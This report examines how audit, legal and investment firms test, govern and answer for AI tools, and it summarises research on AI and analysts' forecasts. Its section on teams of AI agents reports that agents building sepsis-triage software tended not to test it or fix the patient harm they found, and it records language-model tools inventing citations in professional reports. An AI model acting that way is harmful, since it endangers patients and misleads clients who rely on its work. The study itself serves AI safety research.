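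Firms have to rely heavily on testing because they can rarely inspect how a language model works. Vendors may not reveal the training data, and a firm may be unable to examine the logic of components it has bought. The FRC suggests testing ordinary, unusual and diverse cases, as well as cases that target known weaknesses such as overconfidence.

Some tools don't go through a central team. In discussions held by the IAASB (2026), the international body that sets auditing standards, participants described AI applications built by global networks, individual firms and the teams on particular audits. A team that builds its own tool knows the client well, but it also has a deadline and an interest in finding that the tool works.

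### What a model update changes

When a firm replaces the model inside an approved tool, its existing evidence is about the old model. The new model may be better in general but worse at this task. For example, it might write clearer summaries but cite the labelled passages less consistently, because specialists had adjusted the prompts to suit the old model. Staff training can also go out of date. If the old model tended to leave out small legal disputes and the new one tends to exaggerate them, reviewers trained on the old model will be looking for the wrong mistake.

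Version control means tracking which version of each component is in use and controlling when a new one replaces it. The FRC recommends it because either the firm or an outside supplier may update a component. Version control lets a firm hold back an update until it has tested it. The FRC also suggests recertifying a tool when an update materially alters its performance, when staff want to use it for something materially different, when problems appear, when standards or policies change, or after a set time.

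A firm often can't tell whether an update has materially changed a tool's performance until it has tested the new version. A sensible approach is to keep the original test cases, run them on every proposed update, and do a full certification if the results differ materially.

Small differences in error rates are hard to detect. Suppose the old version made an error in 3% of summaries and the new one makes an error in 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the firm would need to check about 1,500 summaries from each version if it used separate sets of documents. It would usually need fewer if it ran both versions on the same documents. A test on 50 summaries would catch a severe drop in quality but would probably miss this increase in errors.

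### The regulator's review of six firms

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (June 2025) examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC certified automated tools. The regulator sent the firms an information request in April 2024, met each of them that summer, inspected their policies and looked at a small sample of tools. Because much of the evidence came from the firms themselves, the review is a better guide to what procedures they had than to how well staff followed them.

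It covered automated audit tools, most of which used no generative AI. At the time, the firms were using generative AI mainly for tools such as staff chatbots, not to gather audit evidence or assess risk. The firms acknowledged that their existing certification might not address the extra risks of AI and were planning changes. Their practices may have improved considerably since then.

All six firms had a certification process, although some lacked a formal written policy. Most applied the same process to every centrally certified tool, regardless of risk. Only two explicitly recorded a tool's limitations in their certification templates, while others relied on training and guidance to communicate them. Some tools that predated the formal process had never been through it.

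The firms knew much less about what happened after approval. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They generally monitored only the more widely used tools, mostly by counting how many audit teams used them, typically for licensing purposes. These counts don't measure whether a tool helped teams find misstatements.

Most firms recertified a tool only when it changed, and they usually relied on the tool's owner to notice when a change required recertification. Two firms asked owners to confirm every year whether anything significant had changed. One required recertification at least every three years, which is a useful extra check for stable software but would be far too infrequent as the main check on a language model.

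The firms also did not generally monitor whether teams used only authorised, current tools. They relied instead on controls such as restricting downloads and removing old versions. Blocking downloads would not stop an auditor from opening a public chatbot in a browser.

The FRC encouraged the firms to develop measures of how tools affect audit quality. Its 2026 guidance goes somewhat further, suggesting that it may be valuable for them to monitor the quality and consistency of outputs, patterns of failure, unexpected behaviour and the effect on audits. The guidance doesn't report whether any of the six firms has started to measure that effect.

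Firms may face more pressure. ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* notes that the FRC calls the guidance a "conceptual foundation" for its future work, and advises firms to make aligning with it a compliance priority. In the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality*, published in July 2026, its head of supervision, Anthony Barrett, wrote that supervision should look beyond inspection results to firms' processes, governance and culture. That could include how they monitor AI.

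### The American guidance and PwC's account

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, issued its own guidance in October 2026. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that one part covers companies' use of AI in financial reporting and the other covers auditors' use of it. The FRC's March guidance covers only audit firms' own tools. An auditor may need both parts of the AICPA guidance, since she could be using an AI tool to check figures that a client's AI helped produce.

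The FRC and the AICPA agree that a firm needs AI policies, competent staff and human review for the tools its auditors use. The FRC focuses on the firm's central teams and explains in some detail how to design and test a tool, while the AICPA gives more attention to the individual audit. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*, reports that audit teams should plan how they will use AI on each engagement, and that the partner in charge should understand the tools, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them properly.

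These approaches work well together, but a partner who finds a tool on the approved list learns only that the firm approved it for some purpose. She also needs to know which uses and which version the approval covers. A short certificate attached to each tool could list both, along with the tool's known weaknesses and the review it requires. According to Bacudo, the AICPA plans to add more questions and answers on auditors' use of AI.

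PwC's public account is much less specific. Cohn (2026), in *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight*, reported in September that the firm had been expanding its use of AI while keeping controls on it. PwC says in *Our focus on audit quality* (2026), a summary of its US audit quality report, that it provides guidance and training with its generative AI tools and that audit "decisions and conclusions remain human-led". PwC's *Experience beyond numbers* describes tools that review supporting schedules in real time "with appropriate human oversight".

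These statements are consistent with the FRC's safeguards, but they are too general for an outsider to assess. "Appropriate" oversight might mean that an auditor reads every source document or only glances at a list of exceptions. To judge PwC's controls, a client would need details such as the highest error rate the firm allows when approving a tool, what share of the tool's outputs reviewers change, and how often the firm has withdrawn a tool.

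Firms also have commercial reasons to describe their AI favourably. *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) reports that the FRC warned audit firms in November not to overhype AI in order to sell clients extra services. An auditor trying to sell a client more work may find it harder to challenge that client's accounts.

### What have outsiders tested?

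The PCAOB (2026), the US regulator of public-company auditors, reviewed 64 finished PwC audits in 2025 and found significant deficiencies in six, mostly in the testing of revenue and long-lived assets. PwC reports that this 9% rate was down from 16% in the previous year's inspection report. The improvement could be real, but these figures aren't enough to establish it, because even if the 64 audits were a random sample, six deficient ones would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 19%.

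TheCorporateCounsel.net's *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026) reports a larger improvement at EY, whose deficiency rate fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. EY called this the "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent that included wider use of AI. The inspectors' finding supports the claim that EY's audits improved, but the explanation comes from EY. The investment also paid for training and for moving staff to the areas that needed most judgment, and either might have helped more than the AI. PwC's rate also fell in the same period, so something that affected both firms may have contributed.

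The firms' usual quality measures don't isolate the effect of AI either. PwC's *How we're committed to high-quality audits*, from its UK firm, gives three main measures: 89% of respondents to a staff survey felt proud of their audit work, 89% of inspected files received one of the better ratings, and audit committees gave an average score of 4.6 out of 5. The file ratings are the most useful for assessing AI. If PwC recorded which AI tools each audit used, it could compare ratings for audits with and without them, although self-selection could distort the comparison.

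### What could a firm measure?

A firm could start with records it already has or could easily collect. Each of the measures below can mislead if used alone.

| Measure | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Which tools staff find worth opening | No information about quality |
| Correction rate (share of outputs that reviewers change) | Tasks on which the tool struggles | Falls when the tool improves, but also when reviewers stop looking |
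| Override rate (share of recommendations that staff reject) | Whether staff are willing to disagree | Counts mistaken rejections along with justified ones |
| Share of planted errors caught | How well reviewers detect mistakes | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |
| Independent recheck of a random sample | The residual error after review | Expensive, and the rechecker can be wrong |
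| Fixed test cases rerun on each version | Whether an update made the tool worse | Developers may tune the tool to the test |
| Errors found later | Mistakes that got past every check | Slow to appear, and many never come to light |

Correction rates are easy to collect but also easy to misread. Suppose reviewers change 50 of 1,000 summaries of meeting minutes in spring and 20 in autumn, after a model update. The new model may be better, or reviewers may have started to trust it too much. To find out, the firm could ask someone who has seen neither the summaries nor the reviewers' changes to list the important points in 100 sets of minutes. It could then check the approved summaries against those lists. If the approved summaries leave out more in autumn than in spring, the drop in corrections suggests that reviewers are missing more.

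The best override rate depends on how often the tool is wrong. If managers set a target rate, staff can meet it by rejecting a few recommendations at random. The firm would learn more from rechecking some overrides and some acceptances and counting the mistakes in each than from the override rate alone.

Errors found later are closest to what clients care about, but serious ones are rare. PwC says its US public-company clients had to restate fewer than 1% of their annual financial statements in each of the past five years. If an AI tool cut the rate from 1% to 0.5%, a firm would need about 4,700 audits with the tool and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the change. The firm could detect a change much sooner by counting smaller mistakes, such as those a second reviewer finds before the firm signs its opinion.

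Pilots are another source of evidence, but their results may overstate how well a tool works. Some of the six firms told the FRC that they may pilot tools on lower-risk audits before releasing them more widely. This protects the public, but a tool that works on a simple company's accounts may perform less well on a bank's. The firm should therefore measure the tool's performance again as it starts using the tool on harder audits.

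During a pilot, teams often carry out the ordinary procedure in full alongside the AI's, so the firm can compare the two, as suggested earlier for Better Society Capital. The firm can't make this comparison once the ordinary procedure stops, so it should keep running both on a few randomly chosen audits each year.

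## Who answers for an AI-assisted assessment?

A firm can test a tool carefully, approve it for the right use and still sign something false with its help. Clients and regulators will then ask who is accountable. They may mean who did the work, who had authority to decide, who has to explain the decision, or who bears the penalty. In a small firm without AI, one partner might fill all four roles. AI makes these roles easier to separate, because software can do much of the work but can't be fined or lose a licence.

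### One missed clause, five parties

Suppose an accounting firm is auditing the manufacturer from the earlier example. A junior auditor uses an AI tool to search 300 sales contracts for promises that could cost the company money. The tool misses a clause that obliges the manufacturer to buy back faulty machines. The junior auditor doesn't notice, so the accounts leave out a £4 million liability, and the audit partner signs an opinion that the accounts are sound.

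The junior and the tool did the work, but the partner, who may never have seen the contract, had authority over the opinion. The manufacturer's directors had decided what went into the accounts.

Having to explain one's conduct is a separate burden. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which someone must justify their conduct to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. The junior has to explain herself to the partner, who has to explain herself to the firm and its regulator. The tool's supplier may owe explanations only to the audit firm, and only those their contract requires.

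| | Part in the work | Authority | Must explain to | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Ran the tool and checked its output | Little | The partner | A poor appraisal, dismissal or professional discipline |
| Partner | Directed the audit and reviewed parts of it | The audit opinion | The firm and the regulator | A personal fine or a ban |
| Audit firm | Chose and tested the tool | Which tools staff may use | The regulator and the courts | Fines, damages and lost clients |
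| Tool supplier | Built the tool | The tool's design and updates | The audit firm, under contract | Whatever the contract allows |
| Client (the manufacturer) | Supplied the contracts and prepared the accounts | What the accounts include | Its shareholders and regulators | Action against its directors |

The investors who relied on the accounts don't appear in the table, although they may lose the most money. Fining the partner would not compensate them.

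Some of these roles are easier for a firm to hand to an outsider than others. In Hydari and Muzaffar's theory, this depends on how much work it takes to verify an output and whether responsibility for it can move to another organisation. Extracting dates from contracts takes little work to verify, and a supplier could guarantee its accuracy. An audit opinion takes much more, and the auditor cannot legally pass responsibility for it to a software company. The firm can therefore buy the extraction from a supplier, but it should keep control of the evidence, the review and the sign-off. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their theory with examples but have not tested it on data from firms.

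### What auditors, lawyers and investors owe

Under International Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised), the engagement partner has overall responsibility for the quality of the audit, even when she assigns work to others. She doesn't have to read every working paper, but she must be involved enough to determine that the significant judgments and conclusions are appropriate. The standard's guidance also lists automation bias among the biases that can impair an auditor's judgment. In the example, the partner couldn't escape responsibility by blaming the tool or the junior, though a regulator would still have to consider whether she had directed and reviewed the work properly.

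Under the UK Companies Act 2006, the senior statutory auditor signs the audit report in her own name on behalf of the firm, but signing exposes her to no civil liability that she wouldn't otherwise have. A company that lost money would therefore normally sue the firm, though the regulator could still discipline her personally.

For US lawyers, the main guidance is the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), which applies existing professional rules to generative AI. A lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what her tool can and cannot do. How much she must verify depends on the tool and the task. In one of the ABA's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts may not have to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set that she read herself. Before filing anything in court, however, a lawyer must check the authorities it cites.

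Under the opinion, a lawyer also needs a client's informed consent before she puts confidential details into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter isn't enough. If she bills by the hour, she can charge only for the time she spends, so the client benefits when AI makes her faster. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

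Under the ABA's Model Rules, a supervising lawyer is responsible for a junior's misconduct only if she ordered or knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to prevent or reduce the harm and did nothing. Firms' managers must also make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that keep their lawyers within the rules. The junior remains responsible for her own conduct, but has a defence if she followed a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. That defence does not cover citing a nonexistent case, because the duty not to do so is not arguable.

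Investment advisers in the US are fiduciaries, so they must serve their clients' interests and not put their own first. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2019 interpretation of this duty requires an adviser to investigate an investment well enough to avoid basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. An adviser who bought the manufacturer's shares because of an AI rating would therefore need a reasonable basis for trusting the facts behind the rating. The duty does not make her liable for every investment that loses money.

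The UK also holds individual managers responsible. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can act against a senior manager if it proves that her firm broke a rule in the area she managed and that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. This could apply even to an AI tool she has never used. Reasonable steps for such a tool would probably include finding out who approved it, for what use, and how the firm would notice if it started to fail.

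### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act also imposes duties on firms that use "high-risk" AI systems, but most of these duties do not apply yet. The first large group was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amendment signed on 8 July (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for systems in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

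The European Commission's *Article 26* requires users to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If a firm has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and stop using it. It must also tell people when it uses an Annex III system to help make decisions about them. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already have.

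The firm must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. That excludes the common arrangement where a junior checks the output but can't stop anything. But the duty belongs to the firm, and Article 26 doesn't make the person overseeing the system personally liable.

Many professional uses fall outside these rules. Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, essential services and the administration of justice, but not the auditing of company accounts. For other professions, the best guide is the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

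| Use of AI | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising board minutes for an audit | No | Annex III doesn't list audits of accounts |
| Drafting a client's court submission | No | The lawyer acts for a party, not for the court |
| Preparing an expert report that a court has commissioned | Possibly | The expert may be acting on the court's behalf |
| Drafting a judgment for a judge | Yes | The tool helps a court apply the law |
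| Rating a company's governance for an investor | No | The rating concerns a company, and buying shares is not an essential service |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness for an ordinary loan | Yes | The score affects access to an essential service |
| Ranking a firm's own job applicants | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment |

A law firm could therefore face heavier duties when it uses AI to hire a trainee than when it uses AI to draft a client's defence. The classification depends on how the AI is used, so nearly the same software can be high-risk when a judge uses it but not when the lawyers appearing before her do. The guidelines are a non-binding draft. *Classification of high risk AI systems* (Salgado Areias and Sousa Costa, 2026) notes that the Commission extended the consultation on them to 23 July 2026.

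Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in its summary of the draft. But review can help when the AI's task is also narrow. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. The tool is not high-risk because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

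Every organisation that uses AI at work, whatever the level of risk, already has a duty concerning its staff's AI literacy. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient literacy. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendment, since 27 July 2026 they have instead had to take measures to support it, so regulators assess their efforts rather than the level their staff reach.

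### Deloitte Australia's refund

Management consultants usually need no licence, so they answer mainly through their contracts and reputations. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who break the conditions of their benefits. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

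In October 2025, the department published a corrected version without the invented sources and quotation. The new version disclosed that the work had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the department had licensed and hosted. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

Neither the corrected report nor the department's statement identifies who should have caught the errors. At least two checks must have failed or never taken place, Deloitte's before it delivered the report and the department's before it published it. Anyone patient enough to look up the sources could have found the problem without expertise in welfare law. The disclosure doesn't attribute the errors to the AI tool, though invented citations are a typical fault of language models.

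The four roles were also divided in this case. Deloitte's staff did the work with software under the client's control, the department decided to publish, and both had to explain the result. Deloitte bore the only known financial penalty but kept most of its fee. A reader who learns that some of a report's sources were invented has good reason to doubt the rest, though the recommendations may well have been based on other evidence.

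### The Haringey judgments

The official record is fuller for the Haringey housing claim mentioned earlier, in which a junior barrister relied on nonexistent cases. A High Court judge ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the other side's wasted costs. In June 2025, in *Ayinde v Haringey*, a more senior panel found that the threshold for contempt of court proceedings against her was met but decided not to start them. It referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their respective professional regulators.

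The judges held back partly because other people might have failed too, including those who trained and supervised the barrister, signed off her pupillage and allocated work to her. They said heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners must take practical measures to prevent such errors, and that future hearings would examine whether they had. This extends the duty to explain beyond the person who signed the document to the people who organised her work.

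In another case the panel decided at the same time, the client did the legal research with AI and his solicitor relied on it. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The court referred this solicitor to his regulator as well. He was still responsible for the accuracy of the legal research, even though his client had done it.

### Does signing make people check?

Critics object that sign-off can make a person take the blame for errors she had no realistic chance of finding. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people who had little control over it can absorb the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, while the system's makers and owners escape it.

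Suppose an AI tool has extracted 2,000 facts from a client's contracts, and one of them is seriously wrong. The partner has four hours for review and needs two minutes to compare each fact with its source, so she can check 120. If she chooses them at random, she has a 6% chance of finding the error. If she feared a fine, she might work for eight hours and raise her chance to 12%. She would do better with the tool's test results, which she could use to focus on the kinds of contract it often misreads. She may also lack the knowledge to review some outputs, and the FRC advises firms to have a specialist review these.

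This objection doesn't excuse the failures in Australia and London, because anyone could have looked up the citations. It applies more strongly to an error deep in a long calculation, or to an omission from a summary. A fair rule would hold the signer responsible for checks she could reasonably have made or arranged, and the firm responsible for giving her the time and information to make them.

Defenders of sign-off reply that people check more carefully when their own name is on the document. The UK began requiring audit partners to sign in their own names for financial years starting in April 2008. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found signs of better audits afterwards, along with higher fees. The change coincided with the financial crisis, which makes its effect harder to isolate. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham et al., 2019) found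 no clear improvement in audit quality after the US began requiring firms to disclose their partners' names. The US rule did not require partners to sign personally, which may explain the difference.

Experiments with automation suggest that the effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students made fewer errors of automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for other parts of the task, such as their response time. Having to sign an assessment may therefore do little to protect a partner from automation bias if her firm judges her mainly on meeting deadlines.

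*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), an earlier study of professional pilots, was less encouraging. It found that telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. However, pilots who felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. This is a correlation and may not be causal, since careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible.

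### Judging the process or the result

A firm can hold a professional accountable for how she reached her assessment or for whether it was right. *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) found that people judged better when they had to justify their procedure, but not when they were held accountable for results. One possible reason is that pressure to be right raises stress without showing anyone how to improve.

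*Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a longer experiment that produced a different ranking. The researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew with time, but those accountable for reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. People accountable for both made more accurate forecasts than those accountable only for reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for accuracy.

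The forecasters had months of questions and could learn from the answers. A firm can reproduce this for contract extraction, where someone can quickly check whether a figure is right. Feedback on governance ratings is slow and unreliable, so it makes more sense to assess the process there, provided the firm looks at the quality of the reasoning. If it only counts completed checklists, staff will learn to fill them in whether or not their reasoning is sound.

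### When a team of agents shares the work

Responsibility can also get lost among AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

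Nobody could meet both the safety goal and the budget. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. The budget allowed treatment for at most 14, so staying within it meant missing at least half the cases. Treating the 27 patients needed to reach the safety goal would have cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The researchers could therefore see how each arrangement traded safety against money.

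In the teams, a manager agent divided the software into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. Using a more capable model didn't reliably make the team safer. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about one and five points with two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

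Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to search the agents' records for the cause. Agents tended to stay within their assigned parts. The teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they found it. Across the five models, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the safety gap on the sepsis task. They explained much less of the gap on the news task, so diffusion of responsibility is probably only part of the cause.

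The most reliable remedy on the sepsis task was to name one coding agent as safety lead and have the manager provide a written safety specification. Naming a safety lead that could change any part of the software worked well on its own with only three of the five models. Three other remedies helped less and did not close the gap: telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, having the agents review each other's work, and requiring them to refer safety concerns to the manager.

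The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some with ethically dubious requests such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, proposals from a team of agents scored worse on ethics than a single agent's. Adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised its scores above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised them further. Another AI model scored the proposals, so these results are weaker evidence than the count of missed sepsis cases.

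All the models came from Anthropic, and the software tasks forced a conflict between safety and cost that may not arise in ordinary work. The agents also had no job or licence to lose. The safety lead improved the results because it had a clear task and the power to act, without any threat of punishment. Firms can't assume that people will behave the same way, but the finding is a reason to give someone authority before deciding whom to blame. If five agents each review a fifth of a client's contracts, the firm should have a sixth agent check whether the complete set makes sense, and give a named person the power to stop the work.

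### What to write down

A decision is much harder to explain if nobody recorded how it was made. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that an organisation chart doesn't prove that anyone oversees an AI system. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what she has authority to decide, when she should intervene, where she can escalate a problem, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

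An individual assessment needs more detail. For the manufacturer's governance rating, a useful record might contain the following.

| Entry | Example | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Question and definitions | Does the pay plan reward short-term profit over the next three years? | What was the firm trying to judge? |
| Tool, version and instructions | The approved pay-data tool, its October version and a standard prompt | Did an update or a changed prompt cause the error? |
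| Evidence supplied | The last three proxy statements, but no interviews | What could the AI not have known? |
| Judgment before seeing the AI's, if any | The analyst's own rating of three | Did the AI change her mind? |
| Original AI output | A rating of four, with its reasons | What did the reviewer actually see? |
| Checks made and omitted | All pay figures checked, peer comparisons not checked | Could the review have caught the error? |
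| Changes and disagreements | Rating kept at four, one colleague preferred three | Did anyone object, and why? |
| Decision and decider | The portfolio manager sold half the holding | Who had authority? |
| Reason to reopen | A new pay plan or a change of chief executive | When should someone look again? |

Professionals will probably want to leave out the entry on omitted checks more than any other, because it could help someone sue them. But the entry also protects an honest signer. If the partner wrote that she had checked 120 of 2,000 facts and her firm accepted this, the firm would struggle to claim later that she had promised to check them all.

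People should make the entries as they work, and the system should date them, so that nobody can improve the reasons after learning the result. For an agentic system, the firm also has to record the agent's steps and the tools it used, because, as Hydari and Muzaffar point out, the same request can lead to different steps on another run. They also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when staff put decision rules into prompts that have no owner, version history or tests. For example, an analyst might tell an agent to ignore any lawsuit worth less than £1 million. If she leaves and the instruction remains, the firm will be applying a policy that nobody approved and few people know about.

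Keeping a full record of every small task would take too much time. For routine extraction, a firm could automatically record just the tool, its version and the reviewer, and require the complete set of entries only for assessments that someone signs. It also has to keep the supporting logs long enough. The AI Act requires at least six months, but auditors usually keep their files for five years or more. A firm that deleted its logs after six months could still have the partner's signature in year three but no way to find out what the AI had shown her.

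## Do investment analysts and advisers do better work with AI?

Full records would let a firm check whether its AI-assisted assessments turn out better than its earlier ones. Outsiders can already do this for analysts' forecasts of a company's earnings per share, because brokerages publish the forecasts in reports and the company's actual earnings can later be compared with them.

### What changed when FactSet added AI

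FactSet sells financial data to analysts. On 14 December 2023 it launched Mercury, an AI system that answers questions in ordinary English using FactSet's databases, draws charts and assembles presentations. Existing subscribers paid nothing extra, so many analysts could get it at about the same time. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, revised in September 2026, Xue and colleagues used this launch to study how AI changes analysts' reports.

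The study covers US analyst reports from January 2022 to October 2024. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, counted the distinct sources, topics and analytical methods in each. A report that covers three companies counts as three report-firm pairs. The final sample has 46,853 pairs, from 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokerages.

The researchers compared how reports that cited FactSet changed over time with how other reports changed. Suppose FactSet reports went from an average of 20 sources to 25 after the launch, while other reports went from 18 to 19. The estimated effect would be the first group's gain of five minus the second group's gain of one, or four sources. The actual analysis also adjusts for the date, the analyst, and the company and brokerage in each year. An unusually confusing year for a company, for example, should affect both groups alike.

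After the launch, FactSet reports had 26% more sources, 24% more topics and 21% more methods than expected from earlier levels. Use of charts and forecasting methods grew especially fast. The reports were also about three percentage points more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement. Overall, 29% of reports appeared within that time.

Part of the gain comes from longer reports. When the researchers compared reports with similar word counts, the increases shrank to roughly 18%, 16% and 14%. This adjustment is debatable, because AI may be why the reports got longer.

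### Richer reports, slightly worse forecasts

Xue and colleagues scored each analyst's forecast by taking the median error of everyone who had covered the company in the previous 90 days, subtracting the analyst's own error, and dividing the result by the spread of all the errors. A higher score means the forecast was more accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts.

After the launch, this score fell by 0.157 for FactSet reports relative to the others. If errors for a company typically vary by 10 cents a share, that is a loss of about 1.6 cents. On the same scale, the average forecast in the sample beat the recent median by 0.435, probably in part because newer forecasts use newer information. The drop is about a third of that margin. The plausible range for the drop is about 0.05 to 0.26. Most of the researchers' other analyses gave similar results, but when they adjusted for each analyst's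 record with each company, the estimate fell to 0.097 and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

The reports also led to less trading, with unusual volume around their publication lower by about 21% of the sample average. Investors may have learned less from them or found them harder to digest. Because the reports had also become broader, a client who judged them by breadth would have thought they were improving.

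### Why the researchers blame limited attention

AI can collect evidence in seconds, but analysts still have to check it, weigh each item and combine it all into one forecast. Extra evidence may make their forecasts worse if they don't have enough attention for it. If so, accuracy should drop most for analysts who have the least time for each company. The table shows how analysts' accuracy changed under heavier and lighter workloads, and the results for a machine given the same evidence.

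| Measure of workload | Analysts, heavier load | Analysts, lighter load | Machine, heavier load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies followed (many or few) | −0.174 | +0.044 | +0.025 |
| Size of team (small or large) | −0.191 | −0.020 | −0.002 |
| Companies with forecasts revised that day (several or one) | −0.205 | −0.066 | +0.031 |

All three measures fell more among analysts with heavier workloads, and none of the changes under lighter workloads is statistically distinguishable from zero. But the differences between heavier and lighter workloads are uncertain. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only a larger drop among busy analysts. None of the three differences would be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary two-sided test.

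The machine was a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees. It predicted earnings from 66 inputs, including the positive and negative signals in each report, the company's financial history and other analysts' recent forecasts. The researchers trained it on 70% of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. Its typical error was about 14% smaller than the analysts'. In these tests, the analysts' accuracy score fell by 0.100 for FactSet reports after the launch, while the machine's did not change significantly. Xue and colleagues conclude that the evidence was still good but people had trouble processing it.

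This comparison is less conclusive than it looks. The machine had the company's accounts and the consensus forecast, so it might have done just as well without using anything new in the FactSet reports. Some of its training data also dated from after the forecasts it had to make, an advantage no analyst has.

Other tests support the researchers' explanation. The signals in FactSet reports predicted later earnings about as well as before, which counts against the idea that the AI supplied bad information. The drop was also no larger in reports published soon after earnings announcements, so haste doesn't seem to be the main cause.

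The researchers also found that FactSet reports contained slightly more disagreement between positive and negative signals after the launch, and that forecasts were less accurate in reports with more disagreement. But multiplying the two estimates gives a loss of only about 0.004, a small fraction of 0.157. If attention is the problem, the amount of material probably matters more than how often it conflicts.

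### Did these analysts actually use the AI?

The study's main weakness is that the researchers could see whether a report cited FactSet, but not whether the analyst had used Mercury. The study counts an analyst who took one share-price chart from FactSet as exposed to its AI, but not one who relied on ChatGPT all day and cited only Bloomberg. FactSet had just over 50 clients in its preview programme for AI products by the end of its 2024 financial year, so some of the analysts who cited it may not have had these tools.

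Xue and colleagues looked for signs of AI in the writing. A commercial detector flagged FactSet reports more often after the launch, but the evidence was weak, and the predictability of the wording did not change significantly. Analysts can also use Mercury to find data without using it to write.

The researchers argue that these classification mistakes make the effects look smaller than they are, which would be right if the mistakes were random. But the share of reports that cited FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, and analysts may have turned to it for particular kinds of report. If they used it more for companies that had become harder to forecast, the researchers could be attributing to AI a drop in accuracy that would have happened anyway.

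Two checks make this less likely. Reports that cited FactSet's main competitors showed no similar changes. The researchers also compared analysts who cited FactSet with those who didn't, excluding any who switched, so that the choice of platform for a particular report no longer mattered. Accuracy still fell, by 0.100. The study is therefore reasonable evidence about the effect of adding AI to a data platform, but weaker evidence about the effect on an analyst who uses the AI.

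### Why other studies found improvements

Xue and colleagues discuss two studies with more favourable results. Bertomeu and colleagues studied Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and found that access to the tool helped analysts forecast more accurately. Sheng and colleagues found that generative AI improved investment returns.

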